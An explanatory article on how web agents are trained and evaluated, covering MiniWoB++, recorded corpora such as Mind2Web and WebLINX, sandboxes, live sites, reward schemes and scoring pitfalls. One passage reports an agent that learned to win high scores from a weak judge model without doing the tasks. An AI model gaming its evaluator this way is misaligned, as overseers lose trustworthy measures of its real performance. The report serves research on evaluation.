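# Training and testing web agents: sandboxed sites, recorded data and the live web

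## What does an agent need from a web environment?

A web agent is an AI system that uses a web browser to carry out instructions given in ordinary language. It reads pages, clicks, types, scrolls and follows links until it finishes or reaches its step limit. Most web agents today consist of a large language model, often one that accepts images as well as text, connected to software that operates the browser. OpenAI released one, Operator, to paying customers in the United States in January 2025. *Introducing Operator* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an agent that works from screenshots and can take any action a mouse and keyboard allow, so websites need no special interface for it.

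Developers need an environment in which to train and test such agents. It consists of the pages an agent acts on, a way to reset them, and a way to tell whether the agent did its task. Researchers have mostly used toy pages, recordings and mock sites instead of the live web, for reasons that are easiest to see in an example task.

### A table for four

Suppose the instruction is to reserve a restaurant table for four on Saturday at 7 p.m., using the diner's own account. On a live booking site, the errand can involve all of the following:

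- A cookie notice covers part of the page, and the agent has to dismiss it to reach the search box.
- The date sits in a pop-up calendar, so the agent must work out which date Saturday is and click the right square.
- Availability changes while the agent works, because other people want tables too.
- The site asks for a login.
- It then sends a confirmation code to the diner's phone or email, outside the page the agent is looking at.
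- The last click is irreversible. The diner can cancel later, but nobody can put the restaurant's bookings back to where they stood.

OpenAI's launch demonstration included a similar errand. According to Skift's *ChatGPT Can Now Book Restaurants and Events on Its Own*, the user asked for a table for two at 7 that evening, and the agent searched OpenTable and offered 7:45, the closest time. The user agreed, but somebody else took the slot while the agent was asking for confirmation before the final step, so the agent had to suggest other times before it could complete a booking. The exchange took less than a minute.

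OpenAI also trained that agent to hand control to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles sites use to keep programs out), and to ask for approval before any significant action. In a training run with thousands of attempts, no user is available to take over or give approval.

### The loop

A web agent works in a loop. It receives a description of the current page, chooses an action, and receives a description of the resulting page. In *WebArena*, a set of test websites that researchers run themselves, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) define the environment as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of observations O and a transition function T. The state sₜ is everything true of the browser and the site at step t, including the site's database. The agent receives only an observation oₜ, roughly what the open page shows. It chooses an action aₜ based on the instruction,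 the current observation, and its earlier observations and actions. The environment then moves to a new state, sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ), and the agent receives oₜ₊₁. A trajectory is the ordered record of pages and actions from one whole attempt.

On a restaurant booking site, the state includes which tables are free on Saturday, but the agent can observe this only by running a search. The transition function T is deterministic in WebArena because Zhou and colleagues run the sites and nobody else is using them. On a live booking site, the next state also depends on other diners and on changes made by the site's engineers, which the formula omits.

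The agent receives its reward at the end of the task. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) uses a common version, which gives 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not. An agent that logs in correctly but books the wrong day gets 0. The share of tasks that earn a 1 is the success rate, the figure that most papers report.

An observation can be a screenshot of the page or a text version of it. The DOM (document object model) is the page's full element structure in text. The accessibility tree is a shorter text version that browsers produce for screen readers, and it lists each element's role, wording and a few properties. Even accessibility trees can be long. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) reports some of more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and raw DOMs of more than a million.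 The text versions also leave out how the page looks, including which elements cover others. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to click Google's search button while the auto-complete menu covers it. The click fails, and the agent gets an error message with its next observation. A cookie notice can cause the same problem.

The actions are few and general. In WebArena, the agent can click, hover, type, press keys and scroll; open, close and switch tabs; and go back, forward or to a given address. It can identify an element by its screen coordinates or by a number that the software assigns, so "click [1582]" clicks the element with that number. Much of the appeal is that, in principle, the same dozen actions work on any site.

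### Many attempts and a verdict

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives rewards and shifts towards whatever earned them. With a single number at the end of fifteen or thirty steps, one attempt teaches very little, since a 0 gives no hint of which click was the bad one. A widely used remedy, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with each other. Each attempt gets an "advantage":

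advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

If an agent attempts the restaurant booking eight times and succeeds twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes every action in the successful attempts somewhat more likely and every action in the failures somewhat less likely. This includes the good clicks in a failed attempt, and only training on many attempts corrects for this. If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, there is no difference to learn from, and *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discards such groups. Its agent trained on live websites and needed about 54,000 trajectories on roughly 2,200 tasks, or about 25 attempts per task.

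The comparison makes sense only if all the attempts faced the same problem. If the third attempt takes the last table, the fourth to the eighth will fail whatever the agent does. In *AMBER*, Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give every attempt its own browser session, so that attempts do not share cookies, and, for tasks that change stored data, its own copy of the whole website. This was difficult even on their own machines, and they dropped WebArena's copy of the code-hosting service GitLab because it became unstable when they launched many instances at once. Researchers cannot get private copies of a live site such as OpenTable.

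Testing takes fewer attempts than training, but each verdict matters more. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. The four-point gap is evidence about the models only if everything else was equal. Live search results and sources can vary between runs, so a wrong result is not by itself evidence against the model. For example, an agent that looks for a restaurant table on Tuesday takes a different test from one that looks on Friday evening.

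Each task also needs a way to decide whether the agent succeeded. A checker does this with fixed rules. If the task is to place an order, WebArena's checkers can look for the order in the site's database. This is very strong evidence, but it requires database access, which the owners of live sites don't normally give to outsiders. A rule can instead look for a particular web address or page element, but it breaks when the site changes. People can also read the trajectories, but this takes a lot of labor. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025), at least two annotators labeled every task, and a third settled disagreements. A cheaper substitute is a judge model, a language model that reads the trajectory and decides whether the task succeeded. The judge model built for that paper agreed with the human annotators about 85% of the time.

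A weak judge harms training as well as testing. When Yang and colleagues used a small general-purpose model as the judge, their agent learned to get high scores from the judge instead of doing the tasks. The agent received higher rewards in training than it did under better judges, but its success rate in evaluation was much lower.

A web environment has to supply pages, a reset and a score. In BrowserGym, software that puts many web benchmarks behind one interface, whoever writes a task supplies two functions. The first, setup(), brings the browser to the starting point and returns the goal. The second, validate(), runs after each action and returns the reward and whether the task is over. For benchmarks whose sites store data, another routine restores the server, so that if one agent edits a profile, the change is undone before the next agent starts. *WebHarbor* (2026), which presents a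 collection of imitation websites, says that testing needs stable and reproducible outcomes, and that training also needs pages that respond to actions and resets that work every time.

### Recordings, sandboxes and the live web

A recorded corpus is a fixed collection of saved screens or pages and the actions that people took on them. Mind2Web, from 2023, is the best-known example. The agent gets a saved page and proposes the next action, which scores a point if it matches what the person did. The share of actions that match is the agent's step accuracy. The saved pages never change, so nothing needs resetting. But the agent can visit only the pages that the person visited, and it may lose points for valid actions that differ from the recorded ones. If the person picked Saturday from the calendar, for example, an agent that typed the date into the box may be marked wrong even though typing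 it would also have worked.

A sandbox is any set of sites that the experimenter runs and can reset, so that nothing the agent does affects the outside world. Sandboxes range from the tiny single-purpose pages of MiniWoB++ to WebArena's working shop and discussion forum. Newer ones include replicas of particular commercial websites and sites that AI models write from scratch. *StressWeb* (2026) has ten of these generated sites, including a restaurant reservation system where an agent can try tasks like booking the table for four. In a sandbox, an agent can explore and make mistakes, even book out an entire restaurant, but it can't encounter anything that the builders left out.

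A live site is a website in public use that the experimenter doesn't control. WebVoyager tests agents on 15 of them, and Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark of Xue and colleagues, on 136. Experimenters don't have to build a live site or worry about whether an imitation is realistic enough, but they can't reset it.

### Five qualities to compare

A realistic web environment needs to look and behave like the real web, and behaviour is harder to imitate than appearance. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that controlled environments are too clean, with no pop-ups, cookie dialogs or network delays, and that scores earned there overstate how robust agents are. *WebHarbor* points out that a replica can look right while its search or booking logic is wrong. For example, a replica of a reservation site might show a free table at 7 p.m. every Saturday of the year.

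The number of sites matters because an agent that has practised on a single booking site may have learned how that site works but little about booking in general. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists 4 websites in WebArena (other papers count five or six), 137 in Mind2Web, and 800 live ones in its own benchmark. The counts differ mostly because a sandbox builder has to build every additional site, while a live benchmark mainly needs somebody to write the tasks.

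An agent also needs tasks that require it to log in or change something on a site, such as booking a restaurant table. Checking whether a table is free on Saturday is read-only. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web as read-only, so the benchmarks with the most realistic pages largely leave out tasks like booking. Sandboxes rarely require logins either. Of the seven earlier environments that *WebHarbor* lists for comparison, only WebArena fully requires the agent to log in through the page itself.

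Repeatability means that a task started from the same state will still be the same task next month. Live sites make this difficult because they drift, changing gradually until a recorded task, path or answer is wrong. Repeatability also conflicts with realism, since much of what makes a live site realistic is that the experimenter does not control it. Yuan and colleagues describe a "benchmark trilemma" between realism, reproducibility and scale. They present AI-generated sites as the solution, but whether this works depends on how good the generated sites are.

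Safety is the last quality, since an agent can cause as much trouble by succeeding as by failing. Eight successful training attempts at the restaurant booking on a live site could leave eight tables reserved for people who will never come. Zhang and colleagues partly solve this for testing by letting agents work on the real site and using a browser extension to block the final network request that would commit the booking or purchase. This works only when a single final request commits the action. They also left out tasks that require a code sent by phone, so their benchmark would exclude a restaurant that insists on one.

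## What did MiniWoB and MiniWoB++ test?

MiniWoB splits errands like the restaurant booking into single skills and tests each on its own toy page. The agent has to pick a date from a calendar on one page, fill in a login form on another, and close a dialog box on a third. Shi, Karpathy and colleagues presented MiniWoB in *World of Bits* (2017) as one part of a platform for agents that browse with a keyboard and mouse. They saw two main challenges. The first was to collect a large and varied set of web tasks, and the second was to give those tasks clear rewards and keep them reproducible while the web changes. The toy pages meet the second challenge almost completely because they don't depend on the live web.

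### An inbox 160 pixels wide

The original suite has 100 tasks. Each is a small HTML page in a fixed window 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with the instruction in a yellow strip at the top. A script fills the page with new names, dates, numbers or shapes for each attempt. The agent has ten seconds by default. The reward runs from −1 for failure to +1 for success, and a success earns less the longer it takes. Later researchers usually dropped this time penalty when reporting scores.

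*Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the email task: "Find the email by Ilka and forward it to Krista." The agent clicks Ilka's email in a miniature inbox, clicks the forward button, types Krista's name into the address box and clicks Send. The page's code then checks the result against the instruction and returns the reward. The names change on the next attempt, so an agent that has memorised where to click will fail.

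Some tasks have little to do with browsing. One is a game of tic-tac-toe, and others involve algebra or the angle between two lines. Liu and colleagues used only 40 of the 80 tasks that were public at the time, keeping those that an agent can complete by clicking page elements and typing words from the instruction.

### Recorded airline sites and crowd-written questions

*World of Bits* also had two parts that were more realistic than MiniWoB. FormWoB used the search forms of real flight-booking sites, including Alaska Airlines. Shi and colleagues recorded the traffic between browser and website and played back the stored responses, so the agent could use the airline's own form without contacting its live site. For QAWoB, crowdworkers wrote questions in ordinary language and demonstrated how to find the answers on real websites. QAWoB also used recorded traffic in place of the live sites.

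This method is limited because a recording contains responses only to requests that somebody made at the time. That matters less for a flight form, since the task ends when the agent submits the form and a program can score the submitted fields without the airline's reply. But answering a question usually requires searching and following links, and one unexpected click can lead to a page that nobody saved. Shi and colleagues call the recorded version an "approximation" of the website.

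A year later, Liu and colleagues rebuilt the Alaska Airlines task to control it more tightly. They kept the page but replaced the airline's server with a small JavaScript function and fixed the date at March 1, 2017. With a real clock, the calendar would open on a different month as time passed, and the same booking would take a different number of clicks. Their version never changes, so an agent trained on it never encounters a sold-out flight or a redesigned form. Most later work skipped the airline forms and used only the toy pages.

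### Why random clicking failed

An agent that starts by clicking at random has to finish a whole task by luck before it gets any positive reward. If a task takes k steps and each step offers n possible actions, only one of them right, the chance of success is (1/n)ᵏ. MiniWoB pages have roughly 10 to 50 elements. With 30 choices per step, a four-step task like forwarding an email would succeed about once in 810,000 attempts. The Alaska Airlines form has more than 200 elements and takes at least 11 actions. Liu and colleagues estimated that a random agent's chance of getting any positive reward on it was below 10⁻²⁰, even though the form gave partial credit when some fields were wrong, because the agent first had to fill in every required field.

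The usual remedy was to have the agent imitate human demonstrations first and practise afterwards. But with few demonstrations, agents picked up the wrong habits. On a task with many checkboxes, the boxes to check differed each time but every demonstration ended with a click on Submit, so the agent learned to click Submit too early. Sometimes it got stuck checking and unchecking the same box.

Liu and colleagues used demonstrations to narrow the search instead. From one recording of someone forwarding an email, their program derives a loose recipe called a workflow: click an email title, click a Forward button, type an address into a text box, click Send. The agent follows a workflow, choosing at random among the actions that fit each step. If the inbox held eight emails and the instruction contained two names, it would succeed about once in 16 attempts. The successful attempts are used to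 train a neural network to choose the right email and name. On the hardest tasks they compared, this method did better with 10 demonstrations than imitation followed by reinforcement learning did with 1,000.

They also wrote new tasks, and the extended suite is MiniWoB++. The additions are longer, vaguer or less predictable than the originals:

- The agent has to tick 5 to 12 checkboxes, where the original task had at most 6. The longest version takes 13 steps.
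- The instruction uses synonyms of the words next to the boxes.
- A form's fields change order, or its whole layout changes, from one attempt to the next.
- The agent has to act on every matching post in a social media feed, which can take 12 steps.
- The email instruction comes in wordings that people wrote, such as "Email Alice the email I got from Bob".

With workflows, success on the long checkbox task rose from 0% to 84%, and the agent handled 93% of the reworded email instructions. None of the methods tried worked on the social media task, where the agent scored 0%. In *Learning to Navigate the Web* (2019), Gur, Rueckert and colleagues then reached 100% on several difficult tasks without human demonstrations, by generating smaller practice instructions for the agent to learn from.

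### How agents solved the suite

In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022) returned to the original combination of imitation and reinforcement learning, but with far more data. They paid 77 people to record about 6,300 hours of demonstrations, compared with the 17 hours Shi and colleagues had collected. The recordings contained 2.4 million demonstrations of 104 tasks. They trained a single agent, CC-Net, on all the tasks together, giving imitation and reward equal weight, and its average score matched that of the people.

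With a thousandth of the demonstration data, about six hours, there was no significant gain over reinforcement learning alone. Imitation alone was not enough either, and it scored zero on the flight-booking task. The table compares CC-Net with earlier agents on a few of the skills that a real booking needs. The scores are averages, where 1 means the agent succeeded every time. Humphreys and colleagues had to estimate some of the earlier agents' scores from published charts.

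| Task | People | Shi and colleagues' agent (2017) | Liu and colleagues' agent (2018) | CC-Net (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a dialog box | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Log in | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Use an auto-complete box | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Choose a date | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Book a flight | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

CC-Net's "human-level" performance is an average, and its scores on some tasks were far from people's. It scored 0 on a task that involves deleting a file through a text terminal, where people scored 0.88. On a task with moving objects, it scored 0.88 and people scored only 0.18, most likely because of delays on the participants' network connections. CC-Net also received a list of the text strings that each task required, which helped it with typing. Without the list, it learned to highlight words in the instruction and drag them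 into the text box.

Language models later made most of the demonstrations unnecessary. *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) put two or three demonstrations in the prompt of a general-purpose model, with no further training. The model writes a plan, criticises it and rewrites it. At each step it proposes an action, adjusts it to the page, and rewrites it until the software can execute it. On 55 tasks, this agent's average beat every earlier system except the full CC-Net, and it beat CC-Net without its list of strings by 6%. It still struggled with tasks that needed forward planning, such as tic-tac-toe, and with counting shapes, because its input was only the page's code. *Synapse* (2023) replaced the self-criticism with complete successful trajectories in the prompt, which helps on tasks with many repeated actions.

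In August 2025, jaiswala's *new-results*, posted on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, reported scores for one simple agent program running on different language models. GPT-5 scored 71.5% on MiniWoB, GPT-5-mini 71% and Claude Sonnet 4 70.7%. These scores are below the human-level average of 2022, but the agent had no special training or tuning for the suite. It also read the accessibility tree without screenshots and selected elements by number, so tasks that depend on shapes or on clicking an exact point were probably out of reach for any model. A claim that an agent has "solved" MiniWoB++ therefore means little without a list of the tasks and a description of how the agent sees and clicks.

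The same results are better evidence that the suite no longer separates strong models from weak ones. The smallest model, GPT-5-nano, scored 64.8%, only about 7 points behind GPT-5. On WorkArena-L2, a set of multi-step office tasks in business software, GPT-5 scored 69.4% and GPT-5-nano scored 3.4%.

### What a perfect score leaves out

MiniWoB's toy pages leave out much of what an agent would face on a real site. In the login task, the instruction gives the username and password, the form is the whole page, and the task ends when the agent submits it. There is no code sent by phone and no real account to log in to. Similarly, the email task doesn't send a real email. An agent can get full marks on both tasks without having to check whether an action had a lasting effect on a server, or whether an earlier mistake has changed what it sees now.

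The pages are also short, though Kim and colleagues still left out some commonly used tasks because the code for a few interface components was too long for their model. Real pages can be far longer, and the agent has to find the relevant button among everything else on the page.

Toy pages are also unusually clean. CC-Net's performance fell by 75% when Humphreys and colleagues removed the DOM, and by much less when they removed the image. In MiniWoB++, even drawings appear in the DOM as neatly labelled shapes. One task imitates a CAPTCHA by showing distorted text to copy, but unlike a real CAPTCHA, it also includes the plain text in the DOM, so an agent can copy the text without deciphering the image.

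A MiniWoB score also doesn't show whether an agent can handle unfamiliar designs. Humphreys and colleagues trained and tested CC-Net on the same 104 tasks, with new contents but mostly the same layouts, so a score of 0.97 for choosing a date applies to one particular calendar. Liu and colleagues found that a much smaller change than a new design could lower performance. When they trained their agent on instructions with no more than three checkboxes and tested it on up to six, it succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 100% after training on the full range. This does not prove that an agent will fail on a new booking site, and modern language models have seen many web pages in their training data.

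The tasks are also separate from one another. An agent that can close a dialog, choose a date and log in as separate tasks may still lose track of the goal when it has to do all three on successive pages. *StressWeb* tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on multi-step tasks that took people seven steps on average. Even on the clean versions of the sites, the best model passed only 61% of the intermediate checks. An ordinary MiniWoB++ checkbox task can take at least that many steps, so the number of steps can't be the only difficulty.

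Finally, every instruction has one exact meaning, and the page's code can check whether the agent has carried it out. Humphreys and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the problem of working out what a person wants. A request for a table "around seven, somewhere quiet" is harder to interpret than any instruction in the suite.

### Why researchers still use it

The same simplicity lets researchers run the suite many times with little compute. Humphreys and colleagues report results for their agent, CC-Net, after 2 billion frames of training. CC-Net processed about two frames a second, so this comes to roughly 32 years of continuous browsing, spread over many copies of the pages. An airline would not allow that much automated traffic on its booking site. The rewards are also exact, so an agent can't raise its score by fooling a judge model.

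MiniWoB++ suits experiments on learning methods. *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025) uses it to study affordances, which here means restricting an agent to the actions likely to be useful in a given situation. The agent sees only the pixels. At each step, it chooses one of four types of mouse action and one of 1,024 screen positions, giving 4,096 possible actions. It gets a positive reward only for finishing the task. The researchers could drop all the tasks that involve typing and study only mouse actions. OpenEnv's *BrowserGym Environment Server*, a package for training agents, also provides MiniWoB++ for practising simple tasks before an evaluation on more realistic websites.

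Single-skill pages also make failures easier to diagnose. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning succeeded 99% of the time when a form's layout changed between attempts, but only 5% of the time when the order of the fields changed. With workflows, it succeeded 100% of the time in both cases. On a live airline site, where the layout, wording and available flights can all change at once, it would be very hard to tell which change caused a failure.

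## What do recorded corpora such as Rico, Mind2Web and WebLINX capture, and what do they lose?

The pages in a recorded corpus are as large and cluttered as real ones, unlike the small, clean pages researchers wrote for MiniWoB, because software saved them while people used real apps or websites. But the corpus does not include the working app or website.

### Rico: 72,219 phone screens and no instructions

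*Rico* (Deka, Huang and colleagues, 2017), one of the earliest large recordings, came from phone apps and was meant for designers. Its five intended uses included searching for example designs, generating layouts and modelling how people interact with an app. Rico belongs in the history of web agents because of its collection method. Fan, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *WebChain*, a recent web corpus, credit Rico with pioneering the collection of interactions from real applications, which Mind2Web and WebLINX later extended to the web.

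Deka, Doosti and colleagues (2021) describe how they recorded Rico in *An Early Rico Retrospective*. Thirteen freelancers operated real Android phones remotely through a web browser. Software saved each screen as an image and as a view hierarchy, Android's counterpart to the DOM, which lists every element with its position, text and type. The freelancers spent 2,450 hours on 9,772 free apps and produced 10,811 interaction traces. An automated crawler then replayed each trace on a new copy of the app and spent an hour trying buttons the person had not pressed. In a test on ten popular apps, people and the crawler together found 40% more distinct screens than people alone.

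Rico's workers were told only to use each app as its store description intended, for up to ten minutes. A trace might therefore show someone tapping through a restaurant app without any record of what they wanted. Such traces are fine for studying layouts, but an agent has to learn which taps carry out an instruction like "reserve a table for four", and Rico has no such instructions. It also doesn't label traces as successes or failures, since nobody can say whether a person achieved an unstated goal.

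Deka and colleagues recount that other researchers later used Rico's traces to model how people operate an app, so that a program could test new apps in a similar way. Another team added written commands to some of the screens and used them to train models that turn instructions into actions. But a command that names the button to tap is much easier to follow than a goal, which leaves the agent to work out the taps.

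### Mind2Web: goals, actions and saved pages

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) records crowdworkers carrying out tasks chosen in advance on 137 websites popular in the United States, covering travel, shopping, entertainment, services and information. The workers proposed the tasks themselves, then demonstrated the ones that the researchers accepted. The researchers showed them sample tasks written by ChatGPT for inspiration but did not allow them to copy the samples. The dataset has 2,350 tasks, with an average of 7.3 actions each. Its pages average 1,135 elements, compared with 28 in MiniWoB++.

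Mind2Web's recording tool stored each action as a pair of an element and an operation, such as a party-size menu and "select 4". When a worker clicked an element, the tool blocked the click and prompted the worker to choose an operation, such as clicking, typing or selecting from a menu, which it then carried out. The researchers checked all 2,411 demonstrations, discarding 61, rewording the instruction in 390 and removing unnecessary steps from 187.

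They saved the pages in several formats:

- An MHTML file holds the page, including its HTML, in one self-contained file.
- A DOM snapshot holds the element tree together with the layout and style of the page.
- A HAR file holds the network traffic between the browser and the site.
- A trace file holds the complete record of the worker's session.

The HAR file could support some replay and exploration, much as Shi and colleagues' recorded traffic did for the airline forms in *World of Bits*, with the same limits. In the standard test, the agent gets the page saved at each step and doesn't use the HAR file.

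### From a thousand elements to one score

Real pages were too long for most language models in 2023, so Deng and colleagues built MindAct, an agent that chooses a page element in two stages after simple rules cut the average page to 580 elements. First, a small language model rates how well each element fits the task and the previous actions, and passes on the best 50. Then a larger model picks among these in groups of five, with the option of rejecting all five, and compares its picks again until at most one remains.

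The small model included the right element among its 50 candidates on about 85% to 89% of steps, depending on the test set. On the remaining steps, the larger model could not choose correctly. A low score can therefore reflect poor filtering by the small model as well as poor decisions by the larger one.

Element accuracy is the share of steps on which the agent picks the right element. Clicking a button and clicking the text inside it usually have the same effect, so the scoring program accepts both. Step accuracy, which Mind2Web calls step success rate, also requires the right operation and the right text or menu option. An agent that opens the party-size menu but selects 2 instead of 4 has picked the right element but fails the step. Mind2Web averages the steps within each task, then averages across tasks, so long tasks don't dominate. A task succeeds only if every step is correct.

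Mind2Web's test data has three parts: 252 new tasks on websites that also appear in the training data, 177 tasks on unfamiliar websites in familiar domains, and 912 tasks from two domains, information and services, that are absent from the training data. The best version of MindAct reached a step accuracy of 52.0% on familiar sites, 38.9% on unfamiliar sites and 39.6% in unfamiliar domains. Because the last two figures are so close, Deng and colleagues attribute the drop more to the variety of site designs than to subject matter. Whole-task success rates, in the same order, were 5.2%, 5.1% and 2.9%.

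### WebLINX: instructions that arrive during the task

A Mind2Web instruction is complete from the start, but a user might add details along the way, such as asking for a table and mentioning a high chair only after seeing the options. Lù, Kasner and Reddy (2024) recorded this kind of exchange in *WebLINX*. Eight trained annotators worked in pairs. The instructor made requests through a chat window, and the navigator carried them out in the browser and could ask questions. A browser extension saved the DOM, a screenshot and the positions of the elements at each action.

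WebLINX has 2,337 demonstrations on 155 websites, with an average of 43 turns. These are not 43 browser actions, since about 17 of the turns are chat messages. The researchers used 969 demonstrations for training, 100 for tuning and 100 for an ordinary test on familiar sites. The other 1,168 form four harder tests:

| What is new in the test | Demonstrations |
|---|---|
| The website | 211 |
| The kind of site, such as handmade goods within shopping | 223 |
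| The geographic region | 290 |
| The instructor cannot see the navigator's screen | 444 |

In WebLINX, the goal changes during the conversation, so Lù and colleagues decided that a task success rate would not make sense. They score each turn by its similarity to the recorded one, and an action of the wrong kind gets 0. For a click, the score is the area where the chosen and recorded elements overlap, divided by the total area they cover. For a chat message, it depends on how many short runs of letters the two messages share. For typing into a box, they multiply the overlap score by a text score.

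In WebLINX, small models trained on the recordings beat much larger models without this training, but lost much of their advantage on unfamiliar material. Sheared-LLaMA, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 37.4 out of 100 on the ordinary test and 25.0 across the four harder ones. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model for text and images, scored 12.9 and 10.4 without special training. Another trained model, Llama-2-13B, struggled most with new kinds of site. Lù and colleagues explain that a model that has learned to book seats at one restaurant can adapt to another but struggles to book a medical appointment.

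Some of GPT-4V's low score comes from differences that a user would not mind. The human navigators tended to answer requests with "Alright", and the trained models learned to do the same. GPT-4V wrote "Understood" and lost points for it. But it also made real mistakes, such as typing an email address into a password box.

People also score well below 100. Lù and colleagues asked three annotators to choose the best action at 134 recorded turns, then scored each person's choices against the closest choice made by anyone else. The original navigators got 48 points and the annotators between 45 and 48. They usually agreed on the kind of action but often differed on the exact element or wording. Llama-2-13B got 31 points in the same comparison, or 65% of the original navigators' score. A score of 25 is therefore better than it looks, though still far below a person's.

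### A right answer that counts as wrong

The disagreement between people points to the main weakness of recorded corpora. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes how tests on these corpora normally work. At step 5, for example, the agent receives the page that the person saw at step 5 and the person's first four actions. The test then moves on to the person's sixth page, whatever the agent proposes.

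An agent can therefore never leave the recorded path. If the person found a restaurant through the search box and the agent chooses the list of neighbourhoods, the recording can't show whether the list would have worked. Harmless differences can also count as errors. *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports that Mind2Web's scoring rejected some elements that did the same thing as the recorded one. It also penalised an agent for clicking on a text box before typing in it, because the recorded action was to type immediately. *Act2Intention* (2026) gives a similar example from phones, where pressing the system's back button may count as an error if the person used the back button inside the app.

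Step accuracy penalizes such harmless differences as much as real errors. *GUI-Libra* (2026) illustrates this with a page that offers three actions: the recorded one, another that also works, and one that doesn't. Suppose two agents each choose the recorded action 60% of the time. Otherwise, the first picks the valid alternative and the second picks the bad action. Both have a step accuracy of 60%, but over seven such steps on a working site, the first would always succeed, while the second would avoid errors only about 3% of the time.

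Training on recordings has a related problem. An agent that imitates one person's path learns to follow only that path, and it sees few examples of how to recover from a mistake. Data cleaning makes such examples even rarer. Deng and colleagues removed extra steps, and Lù and colleagues told navigators to avoid unnecessary clicks and had annotators delete any that remained. Such tidy demonstrations don't teach an agent to notice that it has opened the wrong restaurant's page and go back.

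Reinforcement learning does not solve this if the environment is still a recording. Fan and colleagues train agents with a reward for each step:

reward = α × (right type of action) + (1 − α) × (right content)

Each term in brackets is 1 or 0, and α sets their relative weight. A click has the "right content" if it lands inside the element the person clicked. An agent that clicks a different but equally useful link scores at most α. The agent is still learning to match the recording, since no website responds to its actions.

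### What 90% step accuracy is worth

An agent with high step accuracy can still have a low task success rate. If it has a 90% chance of getting each step right, and errors are independent, its chance of completing a seven-step task without an error is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. To complete 90% of seven-step tasks, it would need a step accuracy of about 98.5%.

But errors are rarely independent. An agent that gets every step right on 80% of tasks, and half the steps right on the others, also has an average step accuracy of 90%. It would complete about 80% of seven-step tasks, because all its errors fall in the other 20%. On Mind2Web, MindAct's step accuracy of 52.0% would give a success rate of only about 1% over seven independent steps, but it completed 5.2% of the tasks. Bunched errors and the varying length of the tasks probably explain the difference. Alternative routes and recovery cannot explain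 it, because the step accuracy and the completion rate both come from the recorded test.

On a live site, the success rate can be higher still, because the agent can take a different route and sometimes undo a mistake. *UItron* (2025) points out that one failed step fails a task on recorded data, whereas an agent in a working environment can explore and recover.

An agent's success rate on live sites can also be lower than its score on recorded data suggests. In a recorded test, every step starts from the right page with a correct history, even if the agent got the previous step wrong. On a live site, an error leaves the agent on a page that may look unlike anything in its training, where another error is more likely. The agent may also meet pop-ups that the recording left out. It has to know when to stop, too, which Mind2Web's score doesn't measure because stopping is not one of the recorded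 operations.

Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, tested agents both ways. GPT-4V described its next action in words from a screenshot, and people then matched the description to an element on the page. The study compared this setup with other agents, including FLAN-T5, a smaller model trained on Mind2Web. The middle column below shows the results of applying the independence formula to the study's lowest and highest step accuracies.

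| Agent | Step accuracy on recordings | Expected success over seven independent steps | Success on live sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, with people identifying elements | 62–65% | 3–5% | 51.1% |
| FLAN-T5, trained on Mind2Web | 39–54% | 0.1–1.3% | 8.9% |

The formula greatly underestimates both agents. The recordings also understate the difference between them. On new tasks from familiar sites, GPT-4V's step accuracy was only 8.4 percentage points higher than the other agent's, but on live sites it completed more than five times as many tasks. Zheng and colleagues attribute the mismatch between recorded and live results to tasks often having several workable plans, and they consider the live result more informative. However, GPT-4V's live score does not show what it could do alone, because people handled its main weakness, finding the right element. The live test also excluded tasks that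 need a login.

### Recording more than one path

One remedy is to list several correct actions for each step. *OpenCUA* (2025) does this by hand in AgentNetBench, a recorded test for agents that operate whole computers. Agents' step accuracy on this test correlates strongly with their success in a working environment when they are limited to 15 steps. This suggests that much of the problem comes from accepting only one action per step, although the 15-step limit also gives agents few chances to recover from errors.

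*ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older adults, joins several people's recordings of the same task into a graph. A program merges screens that are effectively the same into one node, and the recorded actions become the links between nodes. An agent can start on one person's path and switch to another's where the two meet. It succeeds if it reaches the final node and announces that it has finished. The graph still has no screens for routes that nobody recorded.

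Recording more paths also takes more work, which offsets some of the effort that recordings save. Lù and colleagues collected alternative actions for only 134 turns, and estimated that doing the same for all of their test data would take three annotators around ten months.

### Logins, personal data and the final click

A recording of someone's real account could expose their name, messages and payment details to everyone who downloads it. Rico instead gave workers a name, location, email address and phone number to enter, and showed them any verification messages that arrived, so they could sign up for apps and record the screens behind the login. Rico's crawler alone covered 26% less than the crawler and workers combined, largely because it got stuck at login screens and paywalls.

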